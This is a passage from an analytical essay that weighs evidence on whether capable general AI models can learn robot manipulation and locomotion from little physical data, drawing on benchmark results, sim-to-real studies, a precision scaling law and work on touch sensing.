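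Astra therefore often understood a task that it could not carry out. Zhang and colleagues caution that the interface may be partly responsible, since a list of target positions is a clumsy way to describe a movement that must stay in contact with an object. Unlike the robot policies, the models also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. This may have raised Astra's ranking, but it cannot explain why Astra did 25 times as well as GPT-5.5, which had the same text.

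The researchers also tried Astra on real arms, but stopped because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In the 33 trials they kept, the only task it completed in full was stacking bowls.

Astra's lead over the robot policies did not last. Guan and colleagues list a newer policy, VPP2, with an average of 32.3%.

### Nine models on real arms

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine models control of a real two-armed robot. Each model, in one or more settings, made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, with up to 40 actions per attempt. The researchers gave credit for partial progress. In a task with a safe, for example, putting each of three objects inside earned 25%, and closing the lid earned the last 25%.

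The best models averaged between 45% and 48%, mostly by getting partway through many tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. Leet and colleagues fitted a trend to the models that set a new record between July and October 2026, and found that the top score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The trend covers only four months, and the top score can double only once more because no score can exceed 100%.

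The weaker models wasted many actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, while Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 32–39%. The gap might shrink with more time. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mengzhao Jia and colleagues in which Astra could also write programs and take tens of minutes over a task. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. On an assembly task, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all had a 100% success rate, though Astra was faster.

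The stronger models also handled the faults of a particular robot better. A real arm sags under its own weight, which leaves the gripper slightly off target, and the cameras' different angles make positions hard to judge. Every model had trouble with this, but the stronger ones more often identified these problems and corrected for them. The bowls' sides were also so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The stronger models consistently checked by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they already held. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%.

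These results support the fourth premise as well as the third. The sag of one arm is an example of residual uncertainty, and a capable model could measure enough of it during the task to stack bowls. Measuring the sag did not help with every task. In 180 attempts to stand bottles upright at the edge of the arm's reach, the models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two.

Broad digital ability did not predict which models would do well on the real arms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many digital tests: 63.1 for Opus 5, 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the five stronger models on the arms, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the four weaker ones. These four scores are close together and too few to rule out a relationship. But if general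 ability does carry over to robots, some parts of it probably matter much more than others. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger gap than on the index.

Giving one model more time to reason is a cleaner test than comparing two models, because the training data stays the same. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's average on the real arms from 38.2% at the "high" setting to 48.3% at "extra high", with the same 40 actions. Astra gained nothing from the same change, and in the Anthropic study extra reasoning made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse.

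### First-attempt skill and learning speed

A model can do well on a robot because its first attempt is good or because it improves quickly. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time at first and still does so after ten attempts, while another improves from 10% to 80% (invented figures). The first model can do a job that requires 50% reliability without any additional data, but only the second can learn to do one that requires 80%. A good first attempt comes from the prior and is little evidence of how fast a model learns. Most of the RoboDojo and real-arm results measure first attempts, although a model can correct itself during an attempt.

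Berman and colleagues compared models' first and later attempts at some simple control tasks. In one, a model had to balance a pendulum. In another, it had to keep a ball in the air with a pair of pinball flippers. The researchers had invented the pinball task, so no model could have seen it in training. Most models did about equally well on their first attempts, though two older ones, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did very slightly better than their successors. Mythos Preview was an exception, with many strong first attempts at the pendulum. The newer models did better on later attempts because they were better at working out what had gone wrong and changing their approach.

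This is some of the clearest evidence for the third premise. The newer models learned more from each failure, beyond any advantage from knowing more about the task at the start. The tasks are very simple, though, with only a few moving parts and no objects to grasp.

The learning was also narrow. In another test, models used a map, without a camera, to plan a walking robot's whole route down an L-shaped corridor. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials on a longer and harder course, even after 20 practice runs. The models seem to have learned the right sequence of commands for one corridor rather than how to plan routes in general.

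The models also relied mostly on recent history. When the researchers deleted most of the history from attempts with a robot arm, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only one model did significantly worse.

### What a model does with its own mistakes

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model gains from that history on a real two-armed robot. In one condition, the model saw only the current images and the robot's current state. In the other, it also saw its earlier images, its past actions, its reasons for them and their results. The tasks were to pick up a cable tie, a key and a hex key, with three trials of each.

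Astra succeeded in none of nine trials without the history and in eight of nine with it. Opus 5.5 improved from none to four. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from one to none, so it gained nothing from seeing its own mistakes. With the history, Astra succeeded in 19 of 36 trials, Opus 5.5 in 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none across all twelve tasks in the study.

The result suggests that models differ greatly in how well they use physical feedback. With so few trials, the exact ranking is uncertain. If Astra and Opus 5.5 were equally good at the three small-object tasks, a gap as large as eight to four would occur about 13% of the time. The history also covered only the current attempt. A robot with no record of its gripper's recent movements is badly handicapped, so much of the improvement may come from removing that handicap rather than from learning in the usual sense.

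Zhang and colleagues gave Astra misleading feedback in eight scenes where it normally picked up the right object. It still succeeded in six scenes when every image was mirrored, four when the sign of every coordinate was reversed, and three when a random error averaging 10 cm was added to each movement.

The test with reversed coordinates resembles the experiments in which people reached for targets with a rotated cursor. In one successful attempt, Astra wrote on its fifth move that it had confused forwards and backwards, and it picked up the scissors after 19 moves. People typically need tens of reaches to adapt. But half of Astra's attempts failed, and its instructions contained a hint, because the permitted range of each coordinate had changed sign.

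Astra benefited less from demonstrations than from its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed it one successful performance of each of 34 tasks, recorded with the objects in different places. Over 340 attempts per condition, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% when it saw images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it read a description. The fall with images could be chance, since 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. With the description, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

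Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene. The demonstration may also have taught it little, if it already understood the task and lacked only the precision to do it. On the 15 tasks it never completed without help, it succeeded in two of 150 attempts when given demonstrations with images. Skild AI's S1 and Generalist's GEN-1.5 gained much more from a single demonstration, but they had trained on huge amounts of physical data, and a model may need such data to use a demonstration well.

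### Ten practice attempts

Guan and colleagues built a system called SEEK that lets a model practise a task repeatedly and then try it in a new scene, which none of the tests above did. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. During and after each attempt, the model writes or revises short programs for parts of the task, and the system records what each movement did, including the failures.

In one task, the robot has to pick up a thin coin and put it in a piggy bank. On the first attempt, it couldn't lift the coin by pinching the middle but could by pinching the rim. The model used this to write a program that finds the rim in a new image, grips it and checks the grip with a small lift. By the fifth attempt, the robot needed 72 steps to get hold of the coin instead of 281. A person picking up a coin from a smooth counter would learn much the same thing, probably as quickly.

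Ten practice attempts at each of the 42 RoboDojo tasks raised Astra's success rate in new scenes from 19.7% to 48.0%. On precision tasks, which had seemed to need robot data most, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 35.3%. VPP2, a leading robot policy, scored 35.2% on precision tasks after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. Astra matched it with a tenth as many examples, which it produced itself.

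This is strong evidence for the thesis, with two reservations. The robot was simulated, and simulated coins and tubes behave more consistently than real ones. Guan and colleagues did test four easier tasks with blocks and fruit on a real arm. After five practice attempts, the average score was 83.3, compared with 66.9 for Astra acting directly. People also designed the system of programs and records, so they deserve part of the credit for the saving.

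The same study includes a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. On the 34 tasks with demonstrations, it succeeded 40.7% of the time with no practice, about twice the rate of the original Astra and slightly more than VPP2's 39.3%. On precision tasks, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, half VPP2's rate. With SEEK and five practice attempts per task, its success rate rose to 75.0%, both overall and on precision tasks.

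On tasks where the two versions of Astra started at about the same level, the newer, stronger model learned much more from the same number of practice attempts. In tube insertion, the original model's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 13 to 51 after five attempts, while the newer model's rose from 12 to 80. On the coin task, the original's score rose from 16 to 25 and the newer model's from 24 to 84.

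This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of the third premise on difficult handling, and the result favours the optimists. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model's starting scores come from a simpler set-up, without SEEK's tools for tracking objects and measuring distances. Those tools did not help the original Astra before it had practised, but they might have helped its successor. The researchers also tested the newer model in only ten scenes per task, compared with 50 for the original. Practice did not always help, as the newer model scored 15 at inserting a key both before and after its five attempts.

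Practice can also produce a skill that fits only one case. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote a program to play a piano with two simulated hands. After 33 attempts it played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1, slightly above the 0.89 of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones, the same program scored 0.68. On a passage of Chopin, the score was still 0.60 after 150 attempts.

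### A digital test of learning efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar digital tasks. It is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it uses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a player that uses fewer actions is more efficient than a typical person.

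Astra scored 99.9%. In a closely related run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. In these runs, the software kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next. When Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down, its best score was 62.7%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

At least in these games, a machine now learns from less experience than a typical person does. Forethought expected that AI capable of matching human researchers would need much more data than people to learn each new skill, so progress has been faster than even some optimists assumed.

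A model can learn a game's rules faster than a person and still be unable to put a tube in a rack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 and gained nothing from its history in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, while Astra did extremely well on both. But without practice, Astra scored only 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. In a game, each action has exactly the effect the rules specify, whereas a robot that understands a rack of tubes perfectly can still miss the hole by two millimetres.

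### Better sight, hidden data and slow control

Better vision could explain many of these gains without any improvement in learning. A model that cannot see that its gripper closed beside the key will learn nothing from the attempt. Berman and colleagues found strong signs that vision holds models back. They gave the models a marker that they could move around the gripper's camera image to get the object and distance at that point. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. When written descriptions replaced the images, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were getting more information from the images.

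Better vision cannot explain all of the newer models' advantage. They also improved more from one attempt to the next on the pendulum and the pinball flippers, which require little or no sight because the models receive the positions as numbers. For grasping and inserting, nobody has separated the effect of better vision from that of better learning. If better vision is the main cause, optimists could still count it as a gain in general ability that saves physical data. But that gain would have a limit, because a model that already sees a scene correctly cannot benefit from better vision.

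The models' training data is a harder problem for the third premise. Outsiders don't know what Astra or its rivals trained on. The data may include recordings of robots, simulated arms or material about RoboDojo itself, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot measure how much. If OpenAI added a large amount of robot data between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the jump from 0.88% to 22.48% would be evidence for the importance of physical data rather than of general ability. The same doubt applies to the difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It applies less to the gains a single model makes with practice, because its weights and training data are the same before and after.

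Slow responses limit which tasks the models can do. In the study by Berman and colleagues, balancing a legged robot in real time would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, which is impossible with a real robot. Even with a fixed arm, the fastest model in the tests by Leet and colleagues took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed step. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 38 cents per step but took about four minutes. Faster chips would help, and SEEK helps by keeping programs that run without consulting the model. After five practice attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra needed 14 requests per attempt, compared with 63 when it chose every movement itself.

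## Simulation, chosen experiments, and the limits set by contact

GPT-6.2 Astra practised in a simulator. Simulated practice is only as good as the match between the simulator and reality, so it tests the argument's fourth premise, that little about a particular body or object remains to be measured. If simulated practice were as good as real practice, a capable AI system could learn almost any physical skill without touching an object. A learner can also practise or plan inside a model of the world built from its own experience, or work out which few real measurements would be most informative.

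### Practice in a simulator

Policies usually perform worse on real hardware than in the simulator where they learned, a loss that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. The standard remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers train the policy in thousands of versions of the simulator, each with different friction, weights and motor delays, hoping that reality will resemble one of them. A policy with a memory can do better by adapting during its first few movements, as LocoFormer did.

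OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a way to choose the ranges automatically. Training starts with one simulated world, set to values measured on the real hand. The software widens a range when the policy does well at its edge, such as the lowest friction so far, and narrows it when the policy does badly there.

The researchers tested this by having the hand turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. A policy trained with ranges chosen by people averaged 42.5 positions in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, and one trained for much longer averaged 46.7 and 32.0. The first two policies scored about the same in simulation, so the difference between them was clear only in tests on the real hand.

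Randomization made an even larger difference to the network that located the Rubik's Cube in camera images. When trained without randomization, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulated images and 129° in real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

The hand's policy needed almost no physical data, but it took the 13,000 simulated years of practice. It also depended on the hardware staying the same. An older policy had once averaged 18.8 block positions, but it reached only 4.0 when OpenAI reran it, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

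Training a robot to walk in simulation now takes much less computing. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes control policies trained in 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes. The policies then ran on two models of physical humanoid robot without any real-world practice. A related policy, trained on more powerful hardware, performed a dance of more than two minutes.

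A policy trained without practice on the real robot still depends on information from it. Seo and colleagues explain that a policy's first real run usually reveals something the simulator lacks, so engineers correct the simulator, retrain the policy and try again until it is reliable. The physical data reaches the policy through these corrections instead of through a dataset. A capable AI system could take over the engineers' work and might need fewer rounds, but it would still need trial runs on the robot.

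AI systems have already started building the simulators. In *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent turned smartphone images of a room into a simulated copy. The agent compared the copy with the images from matching viewpoints, set the weight and friction of objects, and checked that they worked, for example by opening a cabinet. People then controlled a simulated humanoid through 45 demonstrations, from which software generated 4,800 more.

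Some of the generated attempts failed because the robot stopped slightly out of place. The software could then move the simulated furniture to where the robot had ended up and run the attempt again, which turned many near misses into useful examples. Doing the same in a real kitchen would take more work.

Policies trained only on this data completed 66.7% of attempts at three long tasks on a real humanoid, 20 percentage points more than policies trained on real demonstrations under matched conditions. Yang and colleagues also raised the success rate under five kinds of changed conditions from 23% to 69% without more real demonstrations. But these results only show the effect of data added to an existing system. The policy started from GR00T N1.7, a robot model that Nvidia had pretrained partly on physical data, and a separate controller trained on recordings of human movement kept the robot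 balanced.

Language models can also write the control program. In *HuGo* (2026), they wrote and tested programs in simulation, and researchers ran the best three for each of two tasks on a real humanoid, with 15 attempts per program. The most successful program for one task worked in 93.3% of attempts and the most successful for the other in 66.7%, both close to their simulated results. Other programs transferred less well, partly because the robot's walking controller followed small movement commands less reliably on the real machine. Finding the best program for each task therefore took very little physical data, just 45 real attempts.

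### Practice on the real robot

A robot can skip the simulator if it learns quickly enough. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, indoors and on grass, mulch and a hiking trail, using about 20,000 recorded moments. An earlier policy for the same model of robot had used 1.2 billion simulated moments, 60,000 times as many, although it had to handle many kinds of terrain and its designers had little reason to limit how much simulated data they used.

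Much of the saving came from extra computation. A reinforcement learning method normally updates its estimate of which movements lead to reward once for each new moment of experience. Newer methods make up to 20 times as many updates, with safeguards against overconfident estimates based on little data. Smith and colleagues combined existing techniques of this kind rather than inventing a new algorithm. They also built in some of their own knowledge by keeping each joint close to its standing position, which proved crucial.

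The Dreamer algorithm uses its computation to practice inside a learned world model, which predicts the result of each possible movement. *DayDreamer* (2022) reports that the same settings worked for the four-legged robot that learned to walk in an hour and for two robot arms, but the arms needed eight to ten hours to learn to pick up and place objects.

Practice is more efficient when the robot starts with some idea of what to do. Levine told Patel that without that, learning from one's own experience takes far too long, as it does when a child first learns to write. In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley gave robots a few demonstrations of tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer, then had them practise while a person corrected some of their mistakes. The robots reached near-perfect success on most tasks after one to two and a half hours of real practice. This is some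 of the best evidence that precise handling doesn't always need a huge dataset, though each policy learned only one task and a person had to supervise.

### What imagined practice can add

World models can also help a robot plan. The robot predicts the results of several movements, picks the one that ends closest to its goal, carries out the first part and then plans again. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, was trained to predict video using more than a million hours of internet footage, and then trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it to plan this way could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had contributed none of the recordings. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, too slow to react if an object slipped.

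Many recent robot models use prediction only to improve learning. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on 245 hours of robot recordings and fine-tuned them on simulated tasks. Models that had to predict four future images as well as the robot's movements succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 72% for models that predicted only movements. When the researchers changed the lighting, camera position and other conditions, the rates fell to 27% and 2%.

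Prediction therefore got far more out of the same recordings, as the optimists would expect, but it did not remove the need for more. The final version, which reached 84% under the changed conditions, was larger, used further improvements in method and had about 6,400 hours of robot and human data, 26 times as much as before.

Levine told Patel that a system can use experience it creates for itself to rehearse and to consider what would have happened otherwise, but cannot learn anything new about the world from it. For example, a robot whose world model has never included wet soap can imagine a thousand grasps of a wet bar, but it will only get better at handling the soap it imagines.

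This is correct, but it limits the thesis less than it seems to. A learner can usually work out much more from recordings than it already has. Smith and colleagues showed this by learning so much from 20 minutes of walking. A capable AI system can also use knowledge from other sources, such as friction equations from a textbook. Levine accepts that people have long used simulators to give robots such knowledge, but expects models trained on real experience to capture more of the fine detail.

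### Pushing a box before lifting it

If a learner knows the relevant physics, it can choose measurements that fill in the missing numbers. Suppose a robot has to lift a closed box of unknown weight from a table. When it pushes the box sideways, the force it needs is:

F = ma + μmg

Here *m* is the box's mass, *a* is its acceleration, μ is the coefficient of friction between the box and the table, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the box slides at a steady speed, *a* is zero, and we can work out only the product of μ and *m* from the push. A steady push of 4 newtons fits a 1 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.41 and a 2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.20 equally well, so a hundred more steady pushes would not tell us which box we have.

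One push that speeds the box up by 2 metres per second every second does separate them. The robot needs 6 newtons if the box weighs 1 kg and 8 newtons if it weighs 2 kg. If each force reading has a typical error of 0.2 newtons, the two pushes give the mass to within about 0.14 kg. If the robot had accelerated the box only a tenth as much, the error would have been 1.4 kg, and the robot would have had to repeat both pushes 100 times to reduce it to 0.14 kg.

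How hard the robot must grip depends on the friction between its fingertips and the cardboard, which the pushes didn't measure. To find it, the robot can squeeze the box lightly and pull upwards until its fingers slip. If this gives a coefficient of 0.5, two fingertips on opposite sides must each press with at least 9.8 newtons to hold a 1 kg box, or about 15 with a sensible margin. The robot has then needed only three short, well-chosen tests to learn what it might otherwise have learned by dropping many boxes.

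People do something similar with even less effort. Brooks describes research by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which people judge what an object is made of, predict the force needed and quickly correct themselves if they are wrong. A robot could often do the same by gripping firmly and lifting the box a few millimetres. It needs the more careful tests mainly when a firm grip might crush the contents.

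In 2024 Marius Memmel and colleagues gave robots a general version of this ability. In one task, a robot had to keep a rod balanced while lifting it, without knowing how the rod's weight was distributed. The robot used a simulator to find the movements that would reveal the most about the rod, tried them on the real rod, and corrected the simulator to match the results. It then used the corrected simulator to work out how to lift the rod. The method needs very little physical data because engineers have already specified which properties might vary. But if a box contains a half-full bottle, readings from different pushes may not fit any single mass, and the learner has to detect that its equation is wrong.

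### Why walking transfers better than handling

Many real robots now walk well using policies trained in simulation, but such policies have had uneven success at handling objects. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to open doors entirely in simulation, using ordinary colour cameras. It opened various real doors up to 31.7% faster than people who teleoperated the same robot. But a door's handle and hinge can move only in limited ways, so the robot has less to control than it would with a loose object.

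Turning an object inside the hand is harder. On a real robot hand, the best policy in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) turned a cube to an average of only two target positions in a row. The researchers had measured the hardware carefully and randomized the simulation, but they still found a large gap between simulation and the real hand.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares several tasks, all without real demonstrations. With ordinary randomization, success at picking up and placing objects fell from 93.2% in simulation to 71.5% in reality, and success at in-hand rotation fell from 65.3% to 32.1%. The paper's own method, which uses a large pretrained model to guide the randomization, reduced these drops to 4.5 and 10.2 percentage points. Better use of general knowledge closed most of the gap for both tasks, but the drop for rotation was still more than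 twice as large.

Poor results on a real robot can come from poor learning in simulation as well as from the sim-to-real gap. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy trained in simulation averaged 25% success on four real tasks, ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging up a mug. The tasks had the same order of difficulty in simulation, so the policies had probably not learned them well before transfer.

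Walking has several advantages over handling objects. The robot's body is the same every day, and engineers have its drawings. Its feet touch the ground at a few places, and the main unknowns are a few numbers, such as friction, load and motor delay, which a simulator can vary. The robot can sense most of what it needs through its joints and balance sensors, without a camera. If a foot lands badly, the next step can correct the mistake. A robot that falls can learn to get up, whereas a dropped cube stays on the floor until someone picks it up.

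Fingers can also switch abruptly between sticking to an object and slipping. In the box example, a robot that pressed with exactly 9.8 newtons would drop the box if the true fingertip friction were 0.45 instead of 0.50. Pressing harder would prevent the drop, but a hand turning a cube can't grip firmly with every finger, because some must slide or let go while others hold on. The hand therefore has to work close to the point of slipping, where small errors in the simulator matter most.

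The fourth premise is therefore much more likely to hold for walking than for in-hand manipulation. In-hand skill is still possible, though, since OpenAI's longest-trained policy averaged 32 block positions on a real hand in 2019.

### The data cost of a tight fit

The strongest quantitative case for data-bound skill concerns precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation to imitate demonstrations of three tasks. In one, a robot arm put a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance between 4 and 10 mm. They found that the number of demonstrations, N, needed for a fixed success rate follows this law:

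log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the clearance in millimetres, and *m*, *n* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. As P gets close to *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster because the fraction is in its exponent. For the peg, *c* is 2.35 mm. For 90% success, *m* is 28.62 and *n* is 7.42. The logarithm must be base 2, because other common bases give failure rates above 100% within the range of data tested.

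With a clearance of 10 mm, the fraction is 28.62/7.65, or 3.74. Adding 7.42 gives 11.16, and 2^11.16 is about 2,300 demonstrations. The same calculation for other clearances, and for 50% success, gives:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

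Halving the clearance from 10 to 5 mm multiplies the data needed for 90% success by more than 130. At ten to thirty seconds each, 305,000 demonstrations would take about 850 to 2,500 hours of robot time for a single task. The law implies that no number of demonstrations would be enough below 2.35 mm.

The larger numbers are extrapolations. The policies were trained on up to about 2,000 demonstrations, so the figure for 5 mm is roughly 150 times the largest training set, and the figure for 4 mm is much larger still. Even so, the law is a serious problem for anyone who expects imitation alone to produce precise robots, because a 4 mm clearance is very loose by factory standards.

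However, the constant *c* changed when Xu and colleagues altered parts of the system. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, it rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. When only the objects' positions varied, and not their angles and sizes, it fell to 1.00 mm.

Changing the demonstrations reduced it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that paused at the hole to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. A second program went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. The policy learned more from these because the first program's response to nearly the same picture could vary with the correction it was making, which left the policy no clear response to copy.

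A better learner might have solved that problem without new demonstrations, perhaps by remembering which correction it had just made. Xu and colleagues agree that adding such memory would be a valid approach. They also point out that their results cover only imitation, so the law describes how much data that way of learning needs. Luo and colleagues' robots needed far less data when they learned by practice, as did GPT-6.2 Astra in simulation.

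Moving slowly and correcting repeatedly can also replace precise prediction. Suppose a peg starts 8 mm off target and each look-and-move step removes three quarters of the remaining error. After three steps, the error is about 0.1 mm, although no single movement was accurate. The Robot Report describes people as imprecise machines that do precise work because they have so many sensors. The method stops helping when the remaining error is too small for the sensors to detect, and it takes time that a fast production line may not have.

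A tool or fixture can remove the need for precision. If a funnel around the hole guided the peg so that a 5 mm clearance worked like a 10 mm one, the task would need about 2,300 demonstrations under the law instead of 305,000. Factories have long used such guides, which suit a fixed workstation better than an unfamiliar kitchen. A capable AI system could design one for each job, saving physical data through engineering instead of faster learning.

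### Touch that nobody has recorded

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues that learning from large datasets worked for speech partly because engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it. Image recognition and language models also relied on ways of capturing and preparing data that people had developed over many years. No such tradition exists for touch, which people cannot yet record, store and play back as they do sound.

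A lot of information is missing. Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes one of Johansson's experiments, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

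The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match, though slowly, using information from her eyes, her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with working fingertips, so it isn't clear that anyone could learn it without them. Physical Intelligence's robots managed most of Holson's household challenges with cameras alone, which suggests that many jobs need less touch than Brooks expects.

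*Dex-X* (2026) supports Brooks's diagnosis but also offers a way around the problem. Copying hand movements from human videos, which contain no touch data, succeeded only 5.2% of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Success rose to 65.9% when the simulated hand practised with force readings at its fingertips, which the simulator supplied.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) applied a similar approach to a real five-fingered hand. The policy learned in simulation to control how hard it squeezed, then held unfamiliar irregular objects and rotated objects in the hand, with movements and contacts much like the simulated ones. But a simulation can only calculate touch. It can represent the force on a rubber fingertip fairly well, but probably not everything the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand detect in damp cloth.

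Companies have also begun to record touch directly. According to Understanding AI, some pay people to do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move like a robot and capture detailed data. A robot can also estimate force from the effort of its motors, as in *FACTR 2*. These signals are crude compared with human touch, but a robot needs only enough information for the job. Brooks is probably right that video alone won't be enough for the most delicate work, but his view that only many years of research can close the data gap is less convincing.

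### Substitutes for real experience

In *Sporks of AGI*, Levine objects more generally to replacing robot data, comparing simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which serves as both spoon and fork but does neither job very well. A robot can learn from a substitute only where it calls for the same behaviour as the real task. A stronger model is also better at distinguishing the substitute from the real task, so it is less likely to apply what it learned from one to the other. Engineers can hide the differences, but then the model loses information it could have used.

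If this is right, greater intelligence could make substitute data less useful, the opposite of what the thesis requires. But Levine also told Patel that models with a strong base of real data get much better at using everything else. A trainee pilot benefits from a flight simulator because the pilot knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft, and a model could gain a similar understanding from real experience.

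One reader replied to Levine that tennis players build most of their skill in drills before moving on to real opponents, so the important question is how much real experience a learner needs. Recent results suggest that a new task can require very little. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task, and in *Zero-HLM* simulated demonstrations worked better than real ones. Levine's argument is stronger for the total data behind such models, which nearly always includes a lot of real experience.

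Instructions are another possible substitute for physical data. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that telling a machine how to do a physical task is no more effective than telling a person how to play the violin, since the student still has to practise. People also rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because they all know how and can't put it into words.

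The company tested this on Holson's challenges. Its pretrained robot model, given less than nine hours of data for most tasks, averaged a 52% success rate. A model trained on images and text was fine-tuned on the same tasks without the robot pretraining. It never succeeded and completed an average of 9% of each task.

General-purpose models have since weakened this argument. Astra did some simulated tasks without demonstrations, so text and pictures may teach more about movement than the earlier test suggested. It still needed practice for most precise tasks, as Physical Intelligence would predict. But a language model can turn what it learns from practice into a program and share it with other robots, which a violin teacher cannot do with a student. The fact that a task requires practice is therefore weak evidence of how much practice each robot needs.

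### Telling a learning problem from a hardware problem

A fault in a robot's hand or sensors can easily be mistaken for a failure of learning. One way to tell them apart is to run the same arm with a controller that has better information. In the peg experiment, the cautious program knew the exact position of every object and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance, so the arm was precise enough. The trained policies fell short because of what they could see or what they had learned, and they improved with a wrist camera or clearer demonstrations.

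The Rubik's Cube hand allows a similar comparison. When sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in 60% of attempts and all of it in 20%. When a vision network estimated the turns from camera images instead, the same policy completed half in 20% of attempts and never completed all of it. More practice at turning the cube would not have made the hidden faces visible, although a better vision network might have inferred more from the images.

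Other failures have nothing to do with data. Physical Intelligence could not attempt to turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside. The robot also couldn't peel an orange with its gripper, but it could with a metal tool. A smarter learner might have thought of using the tool, but no learner could have fitted that gripper inside the sleeve, however much it practised.

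In an earlier post, Brooks lists five advances that useful robot hands need. Two are in software: adjusting a grip from what the hand senses and learning how to approach an object. The other three are cheap mechanisms that can control force, a skin that grips well and lasts, and durable sensors inside the skin. AI could speed up the design of all three, but somebody still has to build the parts and wear them out to find how long they last. Engineers can shorten these tests by rubbing a fingertip faster or harder than factory work would, but they then need real use to confirm the results.
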